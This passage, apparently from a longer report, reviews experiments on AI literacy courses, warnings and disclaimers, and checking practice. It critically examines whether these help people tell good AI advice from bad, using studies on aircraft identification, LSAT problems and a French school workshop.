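A little knowledge of AI could be worse than none if it makes people confident enough to use AI answers but not able to check them. People who took Zhao and colleagues' tutorials on language models became more confident but did not score better on tests, and they never had to accept or reject AI advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults a task with an AI adviser and compared those who knew more about AI with those who knew less.

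### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn, who study international security, started from psychological research showing that people who have learned a little about a subject often become overconfident, then lose some of that confidence as they learn more. They expected a similar pattern with AI, in which people who knew nothing about it would avoid it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

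In 2022, polling firms surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft.

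After respondents answered, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and respondents could change their own. The team member was an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others. Respondents read either that the team member had completed extensive testing and training or that it was still going through them. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

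Horowitz and Kahn measured what they call AI background by combining three scores into an index from 0 to 1. They then estimated how often people with a given index value changed their answer after AI advice, holding other characteristics at the average.

| Part of the index | What raised the score | Weight | Switching at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
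| Familiarity | Having heard or read about AI from friends, family, the news or elsewhere | 2/5 | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | Having programmed; having used certain applications and recognised them as AI | 2/5 | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | Two quiz questions about AI | 1/5 | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | | | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Switching rises and then falls, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. They describe people at the bottom as slightly averse to algorithms, people in the middle as prone to automation bias, and people at the top as better balanced. But on the whole index, switching rises by only five percentage points from the bottom to the peak. Skill at the task mattered at least as much. Respondents who got all five practice rounds wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

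### What the curve measures

Horowitz and Kahn's curve plots a switch percentage, which counts changes for the better and for the worse alike. It therefore shows how readily people follow AI advice, but little about how well they tell good advice from bad.

The task also gave respondents little chance to tell right answers from wrong ones. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AI's advice was no better than chance either, so how often respondents changed their answers could hardly affect their scores. On this curve, "aversion" means less switching and "automation bias" means more, and neither necessarily led to more mistakes.

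One figure in the paper's appendix bears on discrimination. It covers cases in which respondents who did poorly in practice changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. The share of changes for the better rises with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This hints that people who know more about AI use its advice better. But the share would also rise if their first answers were wrong more often, because the AI would have more mistakes to correct.

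Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the 16% switching rate at the top of the knowledge scale describes at most 25 people. The highest score on the whole index was 0.86 out of 1, according to the paper's summary table. At that score, the published coefficients give a switching rate of about 19%, almost the same as the 20% for people with no AI background. Yet Horowitz and Kahn call the high scorers balanced and the people with no background averse.

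### Where a beginner's course would land

If the curve described how one person changes as she learns, a short course could do harm. Suppose a course raises the staff officer's index score from 0 to 0.2. The coefficients imply that she would then change her answer after AI advice 23% of the time instead of 20%. She would have to learn until she was well past the peak before she became less ready to follow the AI than when she started.

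The score at which switching peaks is uncertain. In Horowitz and Kahn's raw averages, it peaks at about 0.2, close to the average respondent's score. In their statistical model, which adjusts for age, education, country and other characteristics, it peaks at about 0.42, and more than three quarters of respondents scored lower than that. The officer would finish her course at the most dangerous point by the raw averages, but only halfway to it by the model.

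But the curve compares different people at one time, and the study did not teach them about AI. Someone who scores 0.4 probably differs from someone who scores 0 in job, interests and willingness to try new technology, and the model adjusts for only some of these differences. A person who likes using machines may have more experience of AI and also be readier to take its advice, even if the experience did not cause the readiness.

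The index is also a poor measure of what a course teaches. Four fifths of it covers having heard about AI, programmed and used AI applications. A two-day course on how language models fail would mostly affect the remaining fifth, and would teach things people seldom learn about AI from friends, such as where to look for a wrong figure.

### The same task at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 respondents from the original survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger did the aircraft task. The cadets had more AI background, with an average index score of 0.41 against 0.25. In the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the young civilians about 18%, after adjustment for other differences. Horowitz and Kahn had assumed that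 the public would do the task much as military personnel would.

Within the study, being at West Point predicted who followed wrong advice but AI background did not, so the result doesn't clearly show that knowledge of AI protects people from over-reliance. The model allowed only for a linear effect of AI background, however, so it could have missed one that rises and then falls. Cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the civilians, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training in decision-making and AI likely explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

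Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures may not measure under-reliance. The researchers say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 civilians with five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 1,560 trials in total, and the paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

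Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates hardly differed. A course could plausibly teach people to ask how well a system has been tested. But knowing this doesn't help anyone spot which of a good adviser's answers are wrong. In this experiment it didn't even help in choosing an adviser, because both kinds were right half the time.

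### Law-school puzzles with ChatGPT

Knowledge of AI may also affect how well people judge the work they do with it, and someone who thinks the work is nearly perfect has little reason to check it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logical-reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open next to each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence after every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

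People using ChatGPT got an average of 12.98 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people attempted the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT seems to have added about three and a half points. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

Participants thought they had solved 16.5 of the 20 problems, about three and a half too many (the paper rounds this to four). Nobody scored more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best result. They also thought ChatGPT would solve 17.7 by itself, about four too many. Much of their error about their own scores may therefore have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Someone who believes it solves nearly 18 problems, and mostly follows its answers, will naturally expect a score of 16 or 17. A course that told people how often the model fails on such problems might correct their estimates of their own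 scores even if it taught them nothing about themselves.

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a scale on which participants rated their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Participants who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. For a participant one standard deviation above average in claimed technical understanding, the overestimate was larger than the average participant's by less than one problem out of 20. Critical appraisal and practical use had no reliable link with overestimation, but people who rated themselves higher on any of the three scales were also more confident in their answers.

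Overestimating the total is different from not knowing which answers are wrong. Fernandes and colleagues measured the second problem by calculating how likely a person was to give a right answer a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Chance would be 0.5, and the average participant scored 0.62. This ability is closer to what the officer needs, although the study tested it on participants' own final answers, not the AI's. Scores on this measure did not reliably correlate with any part of the AI literacy scale.

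In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for judging their own performance accurately and recruited their own comparison group without AI. They report the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that people overestimated their scores in the first study simply because they didn't bother to think about them.

The finding on AI literacy is weaker than the abstract suggests. The participants it describes as having "more technical knowledge of AI" rated their own knowledge, and did so after solving the problems. Self-ratings of AI literacy barely correlate with test scores. People who think highly of their abilities would rate their technical understanding highly and also guess a high score on the problems, which would produce a correlation between the two even if knowledge of AI had no effect.

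People do not always overestimate themselves after working with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-problem final test, and on average they underestimated them in all five conditions, with or without AI. The differences between the conditions were not significant.

### Is this the Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate their performance and people who do well tend to underestimate theirs. Horowitz and Kahn say a version of this Dunning-Kruger effect explains their curve. Fernandes and colleagues say the effect disappears when people use AI. In a news article on the same study, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, Hudson says the effect reverses, because people with higher AI literacy were the most overconfident.

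These statements use the name "Dunning-Kruger" for different things. Kruger and Dunning compared people's skill at a task with their estimate of that skill. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the extra switching to overconfidence among beginners. That may be right, but they never asked respondents how much they thought they knew about AI, so they can't show that the people in the middle of the curve overestimated their knowledge.

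Hudson's reversal confuses AI literacy with skill at logic problems. The participants who did worst on the problems still overestimated their scores the most. The lowest-scoring group got 10.8 right on average and guessed 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and guessed 17.7. Boyes (2025) goes further than Hudson, saying that AI-literate users tend to over-rely on AI. Fernandes and colleagues required everyone to use ChatGPT on every problem, and the correlations they report concern scores and confidence, not how often people accepted its wrong answers.

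Some researchers think the Dunning-Kruger effect is largely a statistical artefact. Scores on a short test depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include many people who were unlucky. If everybody guesses a score somewhat above the average, whatever their ability, the lowest scorers will overestimate the most and the highest scorers the least, even if unskilled people are no worse at judging their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues, aware of this criticism, used a statistical model that separates a general tendency to guess high from random error. With this model, they found the effect in the earlier sample without AI but not in their own.

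ChatGPT may have removed the Dunning-Kruger effect by making people's scores more alike. More than half the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, presumably because they had much the same help, which left little difference in skill for their estimates to reflect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also argues that the Dunning-Kruger metaphor has limits here and that AI decouples people's performance from their judgement of it. For course design, the label matters less than the finding that good and bad performers alike overestimated how well they had done.

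### A lesson in one's own mistakes

If people misjudge themselves, a course could show them their mistakes. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tried this in *Knowing About Knowing* with 249 people recruited online. Participants solved logic problems with four possible answers, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. They did two sets of six problems, and the AI was right on four in each set. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right.

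On the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged their score correctly and 50% for people who underestimated it. They also got 45% of answers right, compared with 61% and 72% for those two groups, respectively. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to under-reliance.

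The comparison is partly circular because He and colleagues sorted people by subtracting their real score from their estimate, and the real score depended on whether they took the AI's advice. The AI was right two thirds of the time and did better than the average participant, so someone who ignored it would lose points and be classed as an overestimator, even if she rated her own ability the same as others rated theirs.

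Between the two sets, half the participants worked through a four-problem tutorial that gave them the right answers and explained any mistakes they had made. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four problems. Participants who had misjudged their first score were off by an average of 1.67 problems before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Trust in the AI, which He and colleagues measured with a questionnaire, stayed the same.

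After the tutorial, the share of right answers rose from 46% to 51% among participants who had overestimated themselves, which was not statistically significant. Among those who had underestimated themselves, it fell from 73% to 55%, a statistically significant drop. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made these people too sure of themselves, or that they lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. A loss of faith doesn't fit the data well, because they switched to the AI's answer about as often as before (48% of disagreements, against 47%). They did so in the wrong cases more often.

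Luck could explain most of this. People who scored higher than they expected on the first six problems had probably been somewhat lucky and would tend to do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial, while people who scored lower than they expected would tend to do better. Luck could also explain some of the improvement in self-assessment, since He and colleagues left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and those people could not have improved. They don't report the same before-and-after comparison for misjudging participants who had no tutorial, which they would need to separate the tutorial's effect from luck. When they compared all participants on the second set, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance at the strict significance threshold they had set.

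### Confidence, discrimination and harm

The studies support three easily confused claims to very different degrees: that knowledge of AI raises confidence, that it fails to raise discrimination, and that it causes harm.

| Study | Does knowledge raise confidence? | Does it fail to raise discrimination? | Does it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Not measured for knowledge of AI | Unclear; the appendix figure hints that discrimination rises | No evidence; more switching, but not necessarily more mistakes |
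| Kahn and colleagues | Not measured | Unclear; cadets followed wrong advice less, but AI background did not explain why | No evidence |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Yes, but weakly and only for self-rated knowledge | Yes, for self-rated knowledge | No evidence; people who claimed more knowledge scored about the same |
| He and colleagues | The tutorial taught people about their own mistakes, and most judged themselves better afterwards | No significant gain in reliance overall | Possibly for people who had underestimated themselves, though luck is a likelier explanation |

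The claim about confidence has the best support, because the Estonian trial, which assigned its lesson at random, points the same way.

Confidence can increase or reduce reliance, depending on what a person is confident about. If the officer is sure of her engineering, she may reject a correct load limit because it looks odd to her. He and colleagues think participants who overestimated their own ability rejected correct answers in this way. If she is sure of her skill with language models, she may relay the 70-tonne figure without opening the annex. A course on prompting seems more likely to make her overconfident about the model, while a course on how models fail may make her overconfident about spotting failures. Evaluators who ask only whether she feels "more confident using AI" can't tell which kind of confidence she gained.

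With about 245 people, Fernandes and colleagues would probably have detected any strong link between AI literacy and knowing which answers were right. But they measured self-reported literacy, and none of these studies compared scores on a thorough test of AI knowledge with the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. Such a comparison would need a task that people can do reasonably well without help, unlike the aircraft task, because otherwise even the best-informed respondents have nothing to check the AI against.

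The hardest claim to establish is that instruction causes harm, because this requires teaching people chosen at random and then counting their consequential mistakes. The Estonian trial did this on a small scale, and the harm there came from too much caution. By contrast, a beginner moving up Horowitz and Kahn's curve would have become more willing to accept the AI's advice.

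## Experiments with short lessons and warnings

A warning reaches far more people than a course. Many chatbots already carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes", and the staff officer's headquarters could print one above every machine-written summary. Such messages are also easy to test. Researchers show them to a random subset of participants and record which advice everyone accepts, as Puppart and Aru did with their four-minute text. Other trials used messages of only a sentence or two.

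### A warning before a medical task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A label above the sample gave the AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative". After some practice, participants classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and another 25 without it.

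The simulated AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, and in all 10 one particular colour had a slight majority of 60 to 40. When the other colour led by the same margin, the AI was right. Vicente and Matute kept the faulty advice out of the first ten samples so that nobody would form a bad first impression of the AI.

In one experiment, 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the next, 198 adults read that AI can help reduce human error, and half of them also read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The last experiment repeated this with 243 adults and added a group that got no AI advice.

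The task had only two possible answers, so participants who made a mistake had followed the AI if its advice was wrong and gone against it if its advice was right. The table compares the two kinds of 60-to-40 sample. Almost nobody made mistakes on the other samples. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | Message | Over-reliance: followed wrong advice | Under-reliance: rejected right advice | Same mistake after the AI was switched off |
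|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Adults | General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Adults, repeat | General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| | General warning, no AI advice | (4% mistakes) | (13% mistakes) | 6% |

Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its wrong advice less than half as often as students who read no figure, and they rejected its correct advice barely more often. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the gap between students told "20% wrong" and those told "80% correct" was far from significant. Only the "20% wrong" and no-figure groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

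Knowing the AI's error rate doesn't seem to be what protected students from its wrong advice. Students who had read no accuracy figure later estimated the error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed the wrong advice the most. Students who had read "80% correct" estimated the error rate at 35%.

The general warning worked well on the first group of adults. Based on group averages, d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.3, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong and a little more cautious about accepting it. In the repeat experiment, the same warning barely reduced over-reliance while the AI was giving advice, and d′ was no higher than without the warning. Averaged over both experiments, people followed wrong advice 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably has a modest benefit.

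Participants in the repeat who had no AI made about two mistakes in 60 samples. Those with AI advice made almost four, whether or not they had read the warning. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off. Their evidence is that the warned group's mistakes no longer differed significantly from those of the group that never had AI, while the unwarned group's mistakes did. But showing an effect of the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

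The warning applied to every recommendation alike, so any gain in discrimination needs explaining. Participants could judge each sample by looking at it. If a warning makes people look, they find the wrong recommendations and confirm the right ones, so extra caution doesn't lead them to reject good advice. The officer could check just as easily if the annex were printed on the back of the summary. The Estonian pupils mostly couldn't solve their puzzles, so being more careful led them to reject good answers along with bad.

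### A disclaimer under every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning that stays on the screen. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each to answer two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The LSAT advice was wrong half the time.

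A quarter of the participants saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might lack their full context. A second group saw the words GPT-4o generated with the least confidence highlighted in red or pink. The third group saw the reasoning but had to work out for themselves which answer it supported. The control group saw plain advice.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The first two columns of figures show their results for the LSAT questions, and d′ and c are calculated from those results.

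| What participants saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The disclaimer reduced over-reliance by 12 percentage points, and under-reliance also fell slightly, from 34% to 29%. The highlighting and the implicit answers reduced over-reliance more but seem to have made people reject more good advice, though this increase was not significant. On these questions, the disclaimer was the simplest intervention and the only one that helped people tell good advice from bad without making them more reluctant to accept advice.

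This result could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. They compared this ratio with the control group's four times for each of three interventions, once on the LSAT questions and once for each of three definitions of reliance on the jars. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, the disclaimer on the LSAT questions, with a p value of .04. A rough calculation that treats all answers as independent puts the change in d′ anywhere from −0.1 to +1.0.

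In the jar task, the disclaimer mostly made people more cautious. The share who fully adopted the advice fell from 47% to 39% when it was better than their own estimate, and from 32% to 21% when it was no better. In signal detection terms, their reluctance to adopt advice (c) doubled from 0.27 to 0.54, while their ability to tell when advice was better than their own estimate (d′) rose only from 0.39 to 0.53.

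Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction on the LSAT questions to interrupt a habit of relying on the model. Another possible reason for the difference is that the two tasks gave people different things to check. A careful reader may find a wrong step in GPT-4o's argument about a logic question. A photograph of a jar hides many of the beans, so someone who follows the disclaimer and looks again learns little. Participants could not verify the advice in the usual way on either task, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources.

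### Programmers and an invented column

A fairer test of caution would use a hallucination that people can catch by checking something in front of them. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment designed around one. According to the protocol, the researchers planned to recruit 550 Americans with programming skills and give them three short programming tasks in Python. Participants would write their own code, then see code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and have the chance to revise theirs.

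Copilot's code was meant to be good in the first and third tasks. In the second, a random half of the participants would get code that referred to columns missing from the data file. Copilot had no access to the file, so it filled in likely column names. Participants could see the file's contents, so they could have caught the mistake by comparing the names.

Leffrang and colleagues found that AI-literate people took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively", so they also took less of at least some good advice. They seem to have been both better at telling good advice from bad and more cautious in general, and the title's "beneficial mistrust" describes only part of this. The abstract gives no figures to show how much each contributed.

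The experimenters assigned the bad advice at random, but they didn't teach anybody about AI, so the experiment also can't show what a lesson would do. They measured AI literacy with a questionnaire, which is a weak guide to what people know. The protocol lists controls for programming skill, trust and attitudes to AI, but participants who scored higher may still have differed in other ways.

However, the study has a strength that is rare in this field. Reviewers approved its methods before data collection, according to the *Registered Reports* page of BISE, an information systems journal. The researchers therefore committed in advance to how they would measure advice-taking and could not drop a hypothesis because it failed. They predicted that AI-literate people would be readier than others to accept good advice again after a bad experience, but the abstract does not report that they were.

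### Lessons that increase reliance

Some lessons make people rely on AI more. The protocol for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated to it 14.1 percentage points more often than people who didn't. The AI was better than the participants on average, so delegating more was mostly sensible. Yet the same readers said afterwards that they were less likely to use AI in future. An evaluator who saw only the questionnaire would have concluded that the lesson discouraged people from using AI.

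Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Some consultants had GPT-4 alone, and others also had an overview of how to prompt it. Those with the overview seem to have done worse than those with GPT-4 alone. Perhaps learning to prompt made them trust the answer more, or perhaps better prompts produced more persuasive wrong answers. The result comes from only one such problem, so it bears on over-reliance but not on whether the overview helped consultants recognise good answers.

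### General messages and specific cues

A general message that AI makes mistakes can only change how readily the officer accepts summaries overall. A specific cue helps her judge which summaries are more likely to be wrong. She might learn, for example, that models often take figures from the wrong table when a report gives several load limits. She can then check the summaries of those reports and accept the rest.

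Vicente and Matute did not tell any group in their experiments that the AI goes wrong when dark cells have a slight majority, so participants had to discover the pattern for themselves. This cue would have been easy to write, and anyone who followed it would have avoided the AI's errors without rejecting any of its good advice. Over 80% of the adults who had AI advice said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning, but many still followed the advice.

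Chiang and Yin (2022) came closest to comparing the two kinds of lesson. They tested short tutorials on machine learning and had people use a model's advice on both unfamiliar cases and cases like those it had learned from. Models are more likely to fail on unfamiliar cases, so noticing that a case is unusual gives people a reason to doubt the model's answer. Tutorials reduced over-reliance among people who could outperform the model, but only if the tutorial was interactive and covered the model they were about to use. People who were bad at the task relied on the model as much as before.

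That last finding limits what any cue can do. If the officer learns that load limits are a weak spot but can neither open the annex nor judge a bridge, she can only reject every load limit. Morrill and Noetel (2023) also reported that a short lesson reduced over-reliance, but this kind of blanket refusal would reduce it too.

Even specific teaching can achieve little if the task is hard. In the experiments in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people studied the patterns that a machine-learning model uses to recognise fake reviews. The tutorials helped, but people's improvement was limited compared with the model's performance. The researchers suggest that spotting deception may be too hard for people and that a short tutorial is not enough to convey the model's patterns. They also think the tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the model, so under-reliance may explain part of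 the gap.

General appeals for caution have a mixed record. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau gave people image-classification advice that got worse during the experiment. According to a summary from their research centre, TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, calling for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which participants followed wrong recommendations even though they had read about the AI's limitations and knew they could overrule it.

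Accuracy figures fall between a general warning and a specific cue, because they describe a particular system but not its individual answers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), people read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which one was telling the truth, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The adviser was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for blind guessing.

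Participants who did not know the accuracy of the 20% adviser relied on it so much that they did worse than they had on their own. When they knew its accuracy, they relied on it less and no longer did worse. They also relied less on the 40% adviser when they knew its accuracy, but this did not make them more accurate than they were alone. With the 60% adviser, knowing its accuracy made no difference, and participants did better than on their own either way.

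Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to people's expectations. People had assumed the weaker advisers were better than they were, and the figure corrected them, while the best adviser performed about as they expected. This effect is useful, but it works by helping people decide whether an adviser is accurate enough to follow at all. If an adviser is wrong four times out of five, people do well to ignore all its recommendations, without needing to know which fifth is right.

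### Warnings about an AI that is rarely wrong

A general warning becomes harder to justify as models make fewer mistakes. The officer in the earlier example becomes more cautious without getting better at spotting errors, and so accepts 12% of faulty summaries instead of 30%, but also only 57% of accurate ones instead of 80%.

If 10 in every 100 summaries are faulty, the warning stops her from passing on about 1.8 of them and makes her reject about 21 accurate ones she would otherwise have accepted. If 2 in 100 are faulty, those numbers are about 0.4 and 23. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If passing on a wrong figure does 20 times as much harm as needlessly redoing a summary, the warning is worthwhile when more than about 6% of summaries are faulty. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, which is conceivable for a bridge, the warning is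 worthwhile when more than about one summary in 800 is faulty.

This calculation assumes that she keeps heeding the warning, which is doubtful. Bo and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. They expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new users and in short sessions, but their experiment took about ten minutes and could not test this. In Vicente and Matute's repeat experiment, participants with AI advice over-relied on it more during the second five wrong recommendations than during the first five, and this included those who had read the warning. The task took about 13 minutes, and the AI was wrong one time in six.

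Even so, this adviser was the most accurate in any of the trials with a known error rate, and nobody in those trials had to stay alert through 50 good answers to catch one bad one. Frequent errors remind people why they need to be careful, so these trials probably overstate how much a general warning would help the officer.

Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. A headquarters could similarly print its warning only on summaries of reports that contain several load limits. The warning would then be rarer and specific to the page the officer is reading.

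Specific cues go out of date. A list of problems that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 would be a poor guide to later models, and an officer who trusted it might check the wrong things. Cues about the information a system lacks should last longer. Copilot invented column names because it had no access to the data file, and a newer model without the file would also have to guess. The officer can ask whether the model that wrote her summary had the annex, which will still be a useful question after the next update. But reading about it in a lesson doesn't ensure that she will remember to ask it with an hour left, which is one reason some courses have people practise checking.

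## Courses in which learners practise checking AI output

Some courses give learners AI output of uneven quality and have them decide what to do with it. The best evidence that this practice changes behaviour comes from a French middle school, where pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop used a chatbot differently two days later.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc and colleagues compared 76 pupils who had attended a workshop with 40 who had not, all aged 13 to 15. The workshop taught pupils how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why sounding fluent doesn't make an answer reliable. After a class discussion of common faults in AI answers, small groups each received a task and a ready-made prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and judged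 the result. If the answer fell short, they reworded the prompt or asked another question.

Two days later, both groups had 90 minutes to work on six science problems with help from a chatbot (usually GPT-4o mini). The workshop had not used these problems or similar ones. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. Three of each pupil's six prompts contained everything the chatbot needed, and three left out something important, so the answer was likely to be generic or incomplete. Nobody told the pupils this. They decided whether to use the suggested prompt or write their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked further questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

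| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor prompt as suggested | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used a good prompt as suggested | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The differences in the use of good prompts and in d′ are not statistically significant, but the other three are. The largest effect is on follow-up questions, which workshop pupils asked about twice as often after using a poor prompt. Within the workshop group, pupils who asked more of these questions also wrote better final answers, but this may be because keener pupils do both.

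Control-group pupils' answers scored about 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they used one. Workshop pupils' answers did not score lower when they replaced good prompts, presumably because these pupils had practised writing adequate ones.

What pupils said about AI on a questionnaire had no relation to their final scores (r = .01), and the workshop barely changed it.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

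Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on problems they noticed. A pupil may sense that a prompt is vague but send it anyway because they can't think of a better one. The workshop had pupils practise rewording the prompt or asking again several times. Practice might help the staff officer in the same way. She may still let the 70 tonnes pass even if it strikes her as odd, but she is more likely to open the annex if she has already checked a dozen other doubtful claims against their sources.

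The explanation is plausible, but d′ is weak evidence for it. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ from whether pupils used or replaced a prompt, so a pupil who noticed a flaw but used the prompt anyway is counted the same as one who noticed nothing. With 116 pupils, they also can't rule out a real improvement in telling good prompts from poor ones.

The workshop pupils were probably a little more reluctant to use any suggested prompt and a little better at picking out the poor ones, although the study reports no difference between the groups in response bias. It measured bias with β, which equals e raised to the power d′ × c, where d′ is the ability to tell good prompts from poor ones and c is the threshold for accepting a prompt. When d′ is small, β stays close to 1 at almost any threshold. The acceptance rates in the table give a rise in c from −0.62 to −0.35 and in d′ from 0.38 to 0.62,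 while β hardly moved, from 0.79 to 0.81.

All of this concerns prompts that the researchers wrote. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are closer to reliance. After using a suggested prompt, workshop pupils distinguished more sharply than the control group between the answers to good and poor prompts (odds ratio 2.52, p = .012), which would be a gain of roughly half a unit of d′. The comparison leaves out problems for which a pupil rejected the suggested prompt, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of answers. Clerc and colleagues also didn't teach or test checking facts against outside sources, which is the skill the officer needs.

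The school timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start, for instance in science ability, which nobody measured. Another 27 pupils, about a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were less diligent than the rest, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The statistical analysis accounts for similarities between answers from the same pupil but not between pupils in the same class, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

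The gain in final scores is the least secure result. It is significant in a rank-based test (p = .040), but a rough calculation from the averages and their spread gives a range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.4. The study didn't test the pupils again, so it can't show whether they still asked follow-up questions a month later.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Clerc and colleagues' workshop combined explanation with practice, so it can't show which of them changed the pupils' behaviour. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) separated the two using an older kind of automation. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, in which an automated aid reported faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check it.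 For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

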